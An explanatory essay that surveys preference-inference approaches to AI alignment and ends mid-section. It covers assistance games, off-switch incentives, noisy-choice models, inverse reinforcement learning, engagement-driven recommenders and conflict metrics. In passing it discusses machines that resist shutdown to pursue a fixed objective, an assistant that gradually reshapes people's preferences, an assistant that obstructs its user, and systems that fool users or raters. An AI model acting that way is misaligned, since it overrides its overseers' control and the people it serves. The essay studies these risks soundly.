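# Inferring what people want in order to reduce conflict, and what happens when preferences change or have no limit

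## What it means to serve people's preferences and reduce conflict

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as people want. In one family of proposals, a system's entire goal is to satisfy people's preferences as far as it can, and it infers those preferences by watching what people do. A preference here is a person's ranking of outcomes, sometimes with numbers showing how much better the person finds one than another. Some supporters expect this approach to reduce conflict as well. A system that knew what everyone wanted could avoid actions that set people against it, and could perhaps find arrangements that set people against each other less often.

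The best-known statement of the idea is *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell wrote it against what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers write down an objective and the machine pursues it, whatever they forgot to include. One of his examples is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that "everything" included his food and his daughter. Russell proposes three principles instead, meant as guidance for the people who build machines:

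1. The machine has one aim, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of evidence about them.

In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Russell compared the first principle with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, one of which requires a robot to protect its own existence. Russell's machine needs no such law, because its only reason to keep running is to be useful to people. He also thinks the principle guards against too much help, because people do not want to become feeble and dependent in the long run. A machine that served their preferences would therefore sometimes decline to tie their shoelaces.

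Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes preferences as being over complete futures, and over gambles between futures, so a person's wish for this evening is only a small part of what she wants. He also defines behaviour broadly, to include choices, failures to act, commands, requests, permissions, and even the objects and institutions that people have built. A spoken request is then evidence about a preference, and the machine should not carry it out to the letter when other evidence suggests the person wants something else.

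In a forum thread, *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, a reader of the book worried that a machine that learns from people who lie, steal and cheat would learn to do the same. One reply was that the machine is supposed to learn what people want, that theft is mostly a means to something else, and that knowing people steal doesn't incline a machine to steal. This addresses imitation but not the person who wants somebody else to suffer, and the first principle has no rule for excluding such a preference.

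### Why people expect less conflict

None of the three principles mentions conflict. The expectation that conflict will fall depends on further arguments, and the one about machines is much stronger than those about people.

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it, since it cannot reach the objective once it is off. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Under the three principles, that reason goes away. Researchers model the arrangement as an assistance game, in which a machine tries to maximise a person's reward function without being told what it is. The reward function gives each action or outcome a number that represents what the person wants. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a human and a robot take turns under a single reward function that only the human can see. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms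 for Assistance Games* (2026), the human and the assistant receive the same reward in every round. The two therefore have no opposed interests in these games, though they can still misunderstand each other.

A small calculation shows why such a machine would accept a veto. Suppose an assistant is choosing music for Ana's evening and thinks there is a 70% chance she would enjoy a certain record. Enjoying it is worth 10 to her, and having it spoil her evening is worth −10. If the assistant plays the record without asking, her expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If it plays nothing, she gets 0. If it asks first, and Ana says yes exactly when she would enjoy the record, her expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. An off switch has the same benefit as asking, because the assistant learns what Ana wants when she reaches for it. Russell reports the general result that a machine uncertain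 about a person's preferences has no incentive to stop the person from switching it off, and often has an incentive to allow it.

That result depends on Ana answering correctly and on the assistant being unsure. If the assistant were 100% certain, playing the record and asking about it would both come to 10, so asking would have no advantage.

The case is looser for people. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, suggests in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that a system sensitive to the preferences of others could avoid doing things that no one wanted. A contributor to the forum thread goes further and expects a well-aligned system to steer people towards actions that conflict less with what others want. There is some evidence that people would welcome this. *MAP* (2025) describes a tool, built on language models, that plans for several people at once. Ten of the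 participants who tried it thought that identifying and resolving conflicts was a suitable job for AI, partly because they found it so draining themselves. But this is a small group, and their relief at handing over the chore isn't evidence that the underlying conflicts got any smaller.

Another argument is that abundance could reduce conflict. Russell estimates that general-purpose AI could raise everyone on Earth to a living standard that is respectable in a rich country (he picks the 88th percentile in the United States), which would mean almost ten times today's world output. He puts the present value of the extra income at $13.5 quadrillion. Wiblin, summarising Russell's book, inferred that so large a gain should in principle remove many reasons for conflict, since countries would do better to cooperate than to fight. His inference is based on the size of the gain and doesn't cover how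 it would be divided.

Russell acknowledges that serving many people is an unsolved problem. In an article in his voice, Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, Harriet comes home starving after a day without lunch. Her robot, Robbie, tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. This is consistent with the first principle if "human preferences" means everybody's, but it creates a new conflict for Harriet, who paid a small fortune for the robot. The guarantee in the assistance game depended on the machine sharing one person's reward function, and a machine cannot share two people's functions when they rank things differently.

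### Kinds of preference, and wellbeing

"What Ana wants" covers several things, which we have so far treated as one. A system that serves one of them may neglect another.

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses or does. A stated preference is one that the person reports when asked. The two often differ. When Ana sets up her music assistant, she tells it that she wants to discover new artists, but every evening after that she skips the unfamiliar songs and plays the same four albums. Economists have long favoured choices like these over statements as evidence of what people want. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace this approach from economics into machine learning, where many systems derive preferences from choices more or less directly. They go on to argue that preferences are the wrong target for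 AI altogether. Choices can also mislead as badly as words. In Russell's example, a chess player makes a losing move, and an observer who assumed that people always act rationally would have to conclude that the player wanted to lose.

An endorsed preference is one that a person stands by on reflection. Consider a smoker who asks for a packet of cigarettes by name and buys it every morning, but wishes that he did not want cigarettes at all. His stated and revealed preferences agree, so comparing them would not uncover this wish. The wish is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences, and one contributor to the forum thread calls having such preferences a key part of being a person. People often behave in ways that contradict their own values, and Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* lists this among the obstacles to teaching machines human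 values.

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person, and it can fall even when they get what they want. A man might rent the flat nearest the station for the short walk to the train, then sleep badly for a year because of the noise. A natural fix is to serve the preferences he would have had with full information. That would have worked here, since he would have rented elsewhere, but Gabriel doubts that it works in general. Following David Hume, he points out that a fully informed and perfectly logical person can still want things that harm himself or others. Gabriel also notes that most accounts of wellbeing include goods such as health, security and social relationships, which an observer can check to some extent without asking whether the person wanted them.

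These problems don't defeat Russell's proposal, because he defines behaviour broadly enough to include the smoker's regrets as well as his purchases. But they show that "satisfy people's preferences" is an incomplete instruction. A system built on revealed preferences would keep supplying the smoker with cigarettes, while one built on endorsed preferences might help him quit.

### What counts as a conflict

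Ana shares the flat with Ben, and the assistant has three options for the evening: Quiet, Low and Loud. The numbers below show how much each flatmate values each option, from 0 (worst) to 10 (best).

| | Quiet | Low | Loud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Ben | 10 | 7 | 0 |

A conflict-free target is an available outcome that every person involved ranks at least as high as any other available outcome. In symbols, an available outcome *x* is a conflict-free target when *u*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*y*) for every person *i* and every available outcome *y*, where *u*ᵢ(*x*) is the value that person *i* puts on *x*. A conflict is a situation with no conflict-free target. Ana's best option is Loud and Ben's is Quiet, so the flat has a conflict. Low is a compromise rather than a conflict-free target, because Ana still prefers Loud and Ben still prefers Quiet.

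Economists more often use a weaker standard. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no available alternative is better for at least one person and worse for none. All three options in the flat are Pareto-efficient. Switching from Quiet to Low means Ana gains 6 and Ben loses 3. Switching from Low to Loud means she gains another 4 and he loses another 7. Switching back reverses these gains and losses, so the flatmates would not both agree to any change.

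The weaker standard does rule out some options. Suppose the flatmates had a fourth option, a badly tuned radio station that Ana values at 3 and Ben at 4. The station would be inefficient because both prefer Low. An assistant that dropped it would help the flatmates but leave their disagreement unchanged.

Every conflict-free target is Pareto-efficient, because nobody can gain when everyone already has a favourite outcome. But a Pareto-efficient outcome may not be conflict-free, as in the case of the flat. Any finite list of outcomes contains at least one that is Pareto-efficient. From any starting point, we can keep moving to an outcome that is better for someone and worse for no one, and because the list is finite, we must eventually reach an outcome where no such move is left. The list may not contain a conflict-free target, however, so a designer who promises to end conflict may be promising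 something that doesn't exist.

Writers on AI define "conflict" differently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses it for any outcome short of Pareto efficiency in a setting where the parties' goals partly agree and partly clash. This definition suits wars and price wars, which may leave everyone worse off than necessary. But under it, Ana and Ben have no conflict on an evening when the assistant plays Loud and Ben lies awake hating it. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a design for robots with several users, records each user's view of an option as plus, minus or zero, and counts identical preferences as free of conflict. On a scale this coarse, both flatmates might give Low a plus, and the record would not show the difference between 6 and 10 for Ana.

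*AI Tour Meeting* (2026) uses a definition closer to the strong one, in which preferences conflict when at least one participant has to compromise on something. Language models played three travellers trying to agree on an itinerary, in 50 simulated meetings at each of three levels of conflict. As conflict rose, discussions got longer, fewer meetings reached consensus and average satisfaction fell. More participants also became what the study calls victims, meaning they ended with a satisfaction score of 4 or lower. Because the travellers were simulated, this is weak evidence about human beings. But it illustrates why agreement is a poor sign that a conflict has gone, since a meeting can reach consensus and still leave a victim.

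### Three ways to bring conflict to zero

The definition of a conflict-free target has two ingredients, the available outcomes and the way each person ranks them. An assistant that wants no conflict in the flat can look for a target among the outcomes it already has, or it can work on one ingredient or the other. (Removing outcomes also succeeds on paper. With Quiet and Loud gone, Low is everybody's favourite by default, and neither flatmate is any happier.)

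The most innocent way to reduce conflict is to find an option that everyone already ranks first. This works more often than one might expect, because some apparent conflicts come from a mistake about what people want. For example, Ben may need quiet only when he has work the next morning and, like Ana, rank Loud first on Fridays. An assistant that noticed this would end the Friday conflict without making anyone worse off. On the other evenings, if the numbers in the table are right, no option is everyone's first choice.

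The assistant could instead expand what is available by buying Ana a pair of headphones. She hears her music loud, Ben hears nothing, and each values the new option at 10, so it is a conflict-free target. Russell's tenfold growth applies the same approach to the whole planet, though he cautions that land, human attention and perhaps raw materials would stay finite and become relatively more expensive. The headphones work only if Ben's preference is about what he hears. Gabriel observes that people also have preferences about how others behave, and if Ben simply dislikes living with someone who listens to loud music, no purchase will help.

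The assistant could also change what people want. Suppose it turns the volume up each night by too little for Ben to object, and after some months he values Quiet, Low and Loud at 2, 6 and 10. Loud is then a conflict-free target. The assistant could instead change Ana's preferences until she no longer cares about music and values all three options at 0, which would make Quiet a conflict-free target.

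Russell warns that a machine might subtly and gradually change a person's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and he compares this with the way culture and propaganda fit people to existing power structures. The Science Focus article likewise calls for ways to prevent machines from satisfying preferences by modifying them. Banning all influence isn't an option, because, as Russell also says, newborn children have nothing like an adult's preferences and acquire many of them from the people around them. Flatmates also change each other's taste in music, and mostly nobody minds. Changing what people want is still a problem, because an assistant that wore Ben down would end with the same scores, 10 for Ana and 10 for Ben, as one that bought the headphones.

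## How a system infers what people want from what they do

A machine built on Russell's principles must infer a reward function from what people did. Designers nearly always collect some choices, add a model of how a person's choices follow from her wants, and search for a reward function that would have made those choices likely. The model of choice causes most of the difficulty, because the same behaviour implies different wants depending on how good the observer thinks people are at choosing what they want.

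When Ben is away and Ana has the flat to herself, the assistant offers her Loud or Low. Over 100 such evenings, she picks Loud 73 times. In the simplest model of choice, people always take the option they value most. Under that model, Ana could have picked Low 27 times only if she valued both options equally, but that wouldn't explain why she picked Loud more often.

### The noisy-choice rule

A more forgiving model assumes that people choose better options more often, without always choosing the best one. Its usual form is the noisy-choice rule, which researchers also call Boltzmann rationality:

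P(*a*) = exp(β·*u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β·*u*(*b*))

P(*a*) is the probability that the person picks option *a*, and *u*(*a*) is the value she puts on it. The sum runs over every option *b* on offer, and exp(*x*) is the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The parameter β measures how consistent her choices are. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she becomes almost certain to pick the option she values most.

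With two options, the odds of choosing Loud over Low under the rule are exp(β × [*u*(Loud) − *u*(Low)]). Ana's record is most likely when those odds are 73 to 27, so β times the difference in value is ln(73/27), or about 1.

The assistant has now learned the product of β and the difference between Ana's values for Loud and Low, but it can't work out either factor separately. In the table of the flatmates' values, which the assistant has never seen, Ana puts Loud at 10 and Low at 6, so the difference is 4 and β is about 0.25. An Ana who cares a great deal and chooses erratically (a difference of 10, with β = 0.1) would choose Loud just as often as an Ana who barely cares and chooses steadily (a difference of 0.5, with β = 2). Watching her for longer wouldn't separate the factors. It would only narrow the estimate of the product, which could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 after 100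 evenings and would be known almost exactly after 10,000.

More options do help. Suppose Ana picks Low over Quiet on 82 evenings out of 100. The product for that pair is about 1.5, so the step from Quiet to Low matters one and a half times as much to her as the step from Low to Loud. If the assistant sets Quiet at 0 and Loud at 10, it can place Low at 6 without knowing β. The rule also predicts that Ana will pick Loud over Quiet on about 92 evenings out of 100. If she did so on only 75, the rule would be wrong about her.

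The missing scale is harmless when the assistant is considering only Ana, since doubling all her numbers doesn't change her favourite option. It matters when the assistant has to compare how strongly she and Ben want things. It can also mislead the assistant about Ana if her consistency varies. Say she is tired on weeknights and β falls from 0.25 to 0.1, but she likes Loud as much as ever. She will pick Loud on only 60 evenings out of 100. An assistant that kept β at 0.25 would estimate the difference in value as 1.6 instead of 4, and conclude that she cares much less about her music on weeknights.

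Designers commonly hold β fixed in this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant way of training chatbots on human judgements, people compare pairs of answers, and designers use the noisy-choice rule to fit a reward function to the comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a fixed β as the standard approach and proposes adjusting it so that comparisons distorted by bias count for less. To do this, designers need some way of knowing which comparisons are distorted, and they may not be able to tell from the choices alone.

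### Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the machine finds behaviour that scores well. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) addresses the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed behaviour that is already optimal. It considers a sequence of situations in which each action affects what the person can do next. An observer therefore has to explain a whole policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. A step that looks odd on its own may make sense as preparation for a later one.

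Ng and Russell began by characterising all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and there are usually many. A function that gives every outcome a 0 always qualifies, because no other behaviour would score higher. Early algorithms picked the function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Later ones mostly switched to the noisy-choice rule, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) recount in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a method for robots that learn from a few demonstrations, represents a person's intent as a short computer program with subgoals and an order for completing them, rather than as a table of numbers.

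Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two flaws in having a robot watch a person, learn her reward function and then act on it. First, a robot that learned she values coffee and adopted her reward function would want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of raising the person's reward. Second, and harder to fix, the method assumes she behaves as if nobody were watching. If she makes coffee efficiently, the robot never sees where she keeps the spare supplies.

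Their solution was the assistance game, in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. A parameter, θ (theta), represents what the person wants and is set at random at the start. In each round, both act and observe what the other did. Both gain when the robot's guess about θ improves, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn without the designer having to program either behavior.

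In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and makes two items, either two of a kind or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumed she was doing this would conclude from the two staples that θ is below 0.5. If every value had been equally likely at the start, it would act on the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint arrangement, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

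People who know that a machine is learning from them therefore have a reason to act differently from how they would act alone, and a machine that ignores this will misread their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the benefit of teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. Simulated demonstrators that acted to inform the robot did better on all three measures than those that acted only to collect the most reward.

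The researchers also varied the level of consistency built into the robot's model of the demonstrator, and the robot did best with a middling value. When the model assumed random behaviour, the robot learned nothing from the demonstrations, and when it assumed perfect behaviour, too many reward functions predicted the same path. So even when an observer is free to choose β, assuming that people are very rational isn't a safe default.

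The model's inventors acknowledge that it has limits. The best joint arrangement requires the person and the robot to agree on their policies in advance, which the inventors call clearly infeasible in reality. The game holds θ fixed, so it can't represent preferences that change over time. Assistance games are also hard to solve because the robot has to plan around everything it might still learn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that cuts the computation by an exponential factor and drops the requirement that the human be perfectly rational.

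### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers tried assistance games only on toy problems, with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested them in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a space 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high. Only the person can see the blueprint. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

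A standard learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for the correct blocks it placed itself, which helped a little. They warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded only for its own work may gain by preventing the person from working.

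AssistanceZero works better because it separates predicting what the person wants from choosing what to do. A neural network predicts which block the person wants at each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, then uses these predictions to try out possible sequences of actions. When it worked with a simulated builder, the assistant completed 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks the builder had to place or break from 200 to 158.

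To train the assistant, the researchers needed a model of how people build, so they compared eight models against recordings of five people. Two of the models assumed that people pursue their goal more or less efficiently, and one of these approximated the noisy-choice rule. Both predicted real players badly, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes when real players finished 25%. Models that only imitated the recordings were much better at predicting the next action, but they built too slowly because their small errors piled up. A hybrid of imitation and planning predicted people almost as well and finished 26% in three minutes. The two efficiency models also produced the worst assistants. Here the noisy-choice rule poorly described someone carrying out hundreds of connected actions, though it may still describe a choice between Loud and Low quite well.

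Sixteen people then did a practice round and built a house under four conditions, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human player. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, the imitator's 1.7 and the expert's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had placed several wrong blocks and the person broke one or two, it removed the others.

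This is good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal from a person's actions and help with it. But the researchers gave every participant a blueprint, so nobody was unsure of their goal or had one they would later regret. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues propose a similar game in which one language model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant completed it. An assistant that merely fooled the user would score badly, an advantage over RLHF, where a fooled rater gives a high rating. The weak point would be the written task description, which stands in for what a real user wants.

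### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

Even if the assistant had watched Ana long enough to predict every choice she will ever make, it would still have to divide her behaviour into what she wants and how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann represent the second part with a "planner", a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Ana's planner contains all her skill, habits and biases. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* are compatible with her policy π when *p*(*R*) = π.

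Their first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof is easy because a planner can ignore its input and always return π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Being cautious doesn't protect a machine that acts on this evidence, either. Whatever policy it adopts, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward function.

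Preferring simple explanations, as scientists do when many curves fit the same data, does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and they show that some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. Suppose for simplicity that Ana always plays Loud. She might be indifferent to everything and play Loud by reflex. She might want only to do whatever she in fact does, and always succeed. Or she might want to avoid whatever she in fact does, and always fail. Each explanation takes little more than a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code, and no explanation can be much shorter than that description, because it has to reproduce the behaviour.

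More troublingly, a preference for simpler explanations isn't enough to tell what a person wants from its exact opposite. Suppose Ana's real reward function is negated, and her planner is changed to pursue the opposite of whatever it is given. The two changes cancel, so the predicted behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer. The noisy-choice rule has the same symmetry, since β = 0.25 with a difference of 4 and β = −0.25 with a difference of −4 both predict that Ana will pick Loud 73 times out of 100.

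The theorem applies only to programming languages that are reasonable in a sense the paper defines, because the length of a program depends on the language, and someone could invent one in which the true explanation happens to be the shortest. The claim that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture. The argument for it is that a true account would have to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and the same person may change their mind when someone asks the question differently. However, the argument from the reversed reward function doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't pick out the true explanation.

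Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that designers must supply assumptions about human error from outside the data. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share some, or we could never agree about one another's motives. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence, and she calls. If she wants money, she calls because she trusts the odds. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she calls because she trusts his confidence and expects to lose. The same call therefore fits two reward functions that are exact opposites. We could probably tell which one she has by watching her play other hands, but we would still be relying on shared assumptions about people.

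Requiring β to be positive is also a normative assumption, and a sensible one, since it rules out the reversed Ana. But the noisy-choice rule treats errors as random, and people also repeat the same errors. Suppose the assistant's screen always lists Loud first, and Ana tends to tap whatever comes first. If *d* is the strength of this tendency, the logarithm of her odds of choosing Loud is β times the difference in value, plus *d*. Her 73 evenings of Loud would then fit an Ana with no preference and a *d* of 1.

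To test whether position on the screen affects Ana's choices, the designer can list Low first for another 100 evenings. If she still picks Loud 73 times, position has no effect. If she picks it 27 times, position explains everything. If she picks it 50 times, her preference and the position each contribute about 0.5. This test works only because the designer has assumed that Ana doesn't care about the order of the list. The 200 evenings don't prove that assumption, since her choices could also be explained by her enjoying tapping the top of the screen.

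Researchers have built similar corrections for known biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. A correction can be wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that a mistaken model of a person can lead a machine to make disastrous decisions with high confidence. Their theorem limits how much additional data can help a designer, but better assumptions can still help if someone is willing to state and defend them.

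### When more engagement means less benefit

Online platforms infer what people want on an enormous scale, and many assume that people want whatever they click on or keep watching. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) work out what happens when that assumption is false, even if the platform is trying to benefit its users. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

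In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as what the user really wants. After each item, the impulsive side takes over with probability *p* and moves straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. If the impulsive side doesn't take over, the reflective side decides whether to stay. It remains interested after each item with probability *q*, and once its interest ends it gains nothing more. An item is worth *v* on average to a reflective side that is still interested, and the time it takes could have been worth *W* elsewhere. For a user who visits at all, the averages are:

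session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term of each formula covers the items the user wanted. The second covers the items she watched only because she couldn't stop, which lengthen the session and reduce the benefit. If the expected benefit is negative, her reflective side doesn't start a session, so the session length is zero.

Suppose Ana watches concert clips on her phone. Each clip is worth 2 to her while she is interested, the time it takes is worth 1 to her, and *q* is 0.8, so she wants five clips on average. The platform then gradually changes its clips so that each one makes her more likely to want another, without making the clips any better.

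| Moreishness (*p*) | Clips watched | Benefit to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

The platform can observe only how many clips Ana watches, so each change looks like an improvement until she abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a benefit of exactly zero.

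Suppose the platform finds clips that hold Ana's interest longer, with *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0. She watches ten clips and gains 10. Her session is as long as the ten-clip session in the table, where she gained nothing, so the platform can't tell from session length alone whether it has served her well.

Moreishness isn't always harmful, because gripping content may also be more enjoyable. If the value of a clip rises from 2 towards 2.8 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1, Ana's benefit climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at *p* = 1/2 and then falls to zero. So a platform that eliminated everything moreish would also make a mistake.

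Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence that could tell the cases apart. A platform could ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed. Ana, for example, wants five clips but watches nine when *p* is 4/5. The platform could also check whether long sessions leave people more or less satisfied, or whether sessions are getting longer while fewer people visit. Finally, it could insert a break and see who leaves. If many people leave at the first interruption, they were probably staying on impulse.

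The paper is a theoretical model and doesn't measure how common the bad case is. It assumes that a user's tastes stay fixed and that the next item always comes from the same mix. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable. Most people would accept that assumption for eating potato chips, but it's less clearly right for someone whose reflective self is merely stern, and who is glad afterwards that she stayed up for a concert's encore.

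### What Twitter's ranking showed people

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two kinds of evidence on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, ranked by predicted engagement. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, saying what emotions each one expressed and provoked, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

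Tweets chosen by the algorithm were more partisan and expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or the reader's own side, depending on the author. Both differences were 0.24 standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings varied among the most recent tweets. The chosen tweets also expressed more anger (0.47), and the gap in anger was larger among political tweets (0.75). Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading them (0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08). Most of these effects are modest, but the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, and labels produced by the language model GPT-4 gave similar results.

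Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm led users to spend more time on the platform, which on revealed preference means they wanted it. When asked, users rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher overall than the most recent ones (0.06), and they rated its political tweets lower (0.18). The political tweets look like Kleinberg's potato chips. The overall result shows that engagement is still some evidence of what people want, though how good that evidence is depends on the content.

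Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same tweets, choosing the ten out of about twenty that the person most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's, and more happiness. Part of this improvement is less encouraging than it sounds, because hostility fell almost entirely through people removing attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed became less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from political opponents. The researchers did not find a significant difference between this feed and the algorithm's in how readers felt about either side.

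The analysis of the third feed was exploratory and used a small pool of tweets, about half of which the algorithm had already picked. People might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if the pool had contained more of them. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit measured their reactions to single tweets, not lasting changes in attitude. Separate experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues discuss, changed the ranking for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between political groups.

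In the audit, ranking tweets by users' stated preferences instead of engagement gave people more of what they said they wanted, but that included attacks on each other. The researchers also tested a version that kept the users' ratings and broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side. But reducing hostility was the researchers' goal, and the users hadn't asked for it.

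## How the preferences of several people are combined into one target

An assistant that works for both Ana and Ben has to turn two sets of preferences into one decision. If its designer also wants it to reduce conflict, she needs a way to measure conflict.

### Measuring conflict

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, propose a score for this. They started from a model of public controversy, which measures how many people in a group disagree about a topic, and adapted it to the goals of people and AI systems. Roughly, the score is the chance that two members of a population, picked at random, hold incompatible goals. For a population of *n* members:

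score = Σ *c*(*i*, *j*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different members, and *c*(*i*, *j*) is the degree of conflict between their goals, from 0 (fully compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive).

In the simplest case, there are two goals and each rules out the other. If *a* members hold one goal and *b* hold the other, the score is 2*ab*/[*n*(*n* − 1)]. For example, if 1,000 tenants share one sound system, and 500 want it loud and 500 want it quiet, the score is 0.5. If 400 of the quiet tenants move out and 400 who want it loud replace them, the split becomes 900 to 100 and the score drops to 0.18. The 100 who still want quiet are no better off, and each of them now disagrees with 90% of the neighbours instead of half.

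Ana and Ben score 1, because the only possible pair disagrees. (Kierans and colleagues describe 0.5 as an upper bound for two evenly matched goals, but by their own formula it is a limit that the score approaches from above as the population grows.)

The full model also accounts for how much people care by giving each member a weight *w* between 0 and 1. It multiplies the conflict in each pair by √(*w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ), the geometric mean of the two weights. To cover several areas of life, Kierans and colleagues calculate a score for each area and average the scores.

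The simulations tested the model on populations of up to 1,000 agents. The score stabilized as the population grew, and it rose with the number of rival goals, approaching 0.75 with four. It was highest when the agents were evenly split. When one side of a two-goal dispute stopped caring, the score for that area fell to zero. These results all follow from the formula, so they confirm that the score behaves as its designers intended but aren't evidence about any real population.

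One case study by Kierans and colleagues involves a shopper, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. When the shopper orders groceries, all three goals nearly agree, and the researchers put the conflict in each pair at 0.1. For household goods, the recommender steers her late at night towards clearance holiday decorations that she later regrets and returns. Here they put the conflict at 0.9 between the shopper and the recommender, 0.5 between the shopper and the retailer, and 0.3 between the retailer and the recommender. Weighted by importance to each party, the scores are 0.09 for groceries, 0.42 for household goods and 0.26 overall. The ordering is sensible, though the researchers chose the inputs. If the shopper stopped minding her impulse purchases, the formula would give about 0.08 for household goods, even if she bought just as many.

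Averaging can also hide the conflicts that matter most. In another case study, pedestrians and self-driving cars have conflicting goals for how to avoid eight kinds of traffic incident. With equal numbers of each and complete conflict between them, the formula gives about 0.35 for collisions with pedestrians but only about 0.11 overall, because pedestrians care little about most of the other incidents, such as a car running a stop sign.

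Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover whether an agent's actions turn out well or badly for that agent. The score can also be low when goals clearly conflict, because the formula compares only pairs of agents. If three friends each want a seat on a two-seat sofa, the score is zero because any two of them can sit, even though all three can't.

### Adding and multiplying values

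A score describes a disagreement but doesn't settle it. To choose between Quiet, Low and Loud, the assistant needs a rule.

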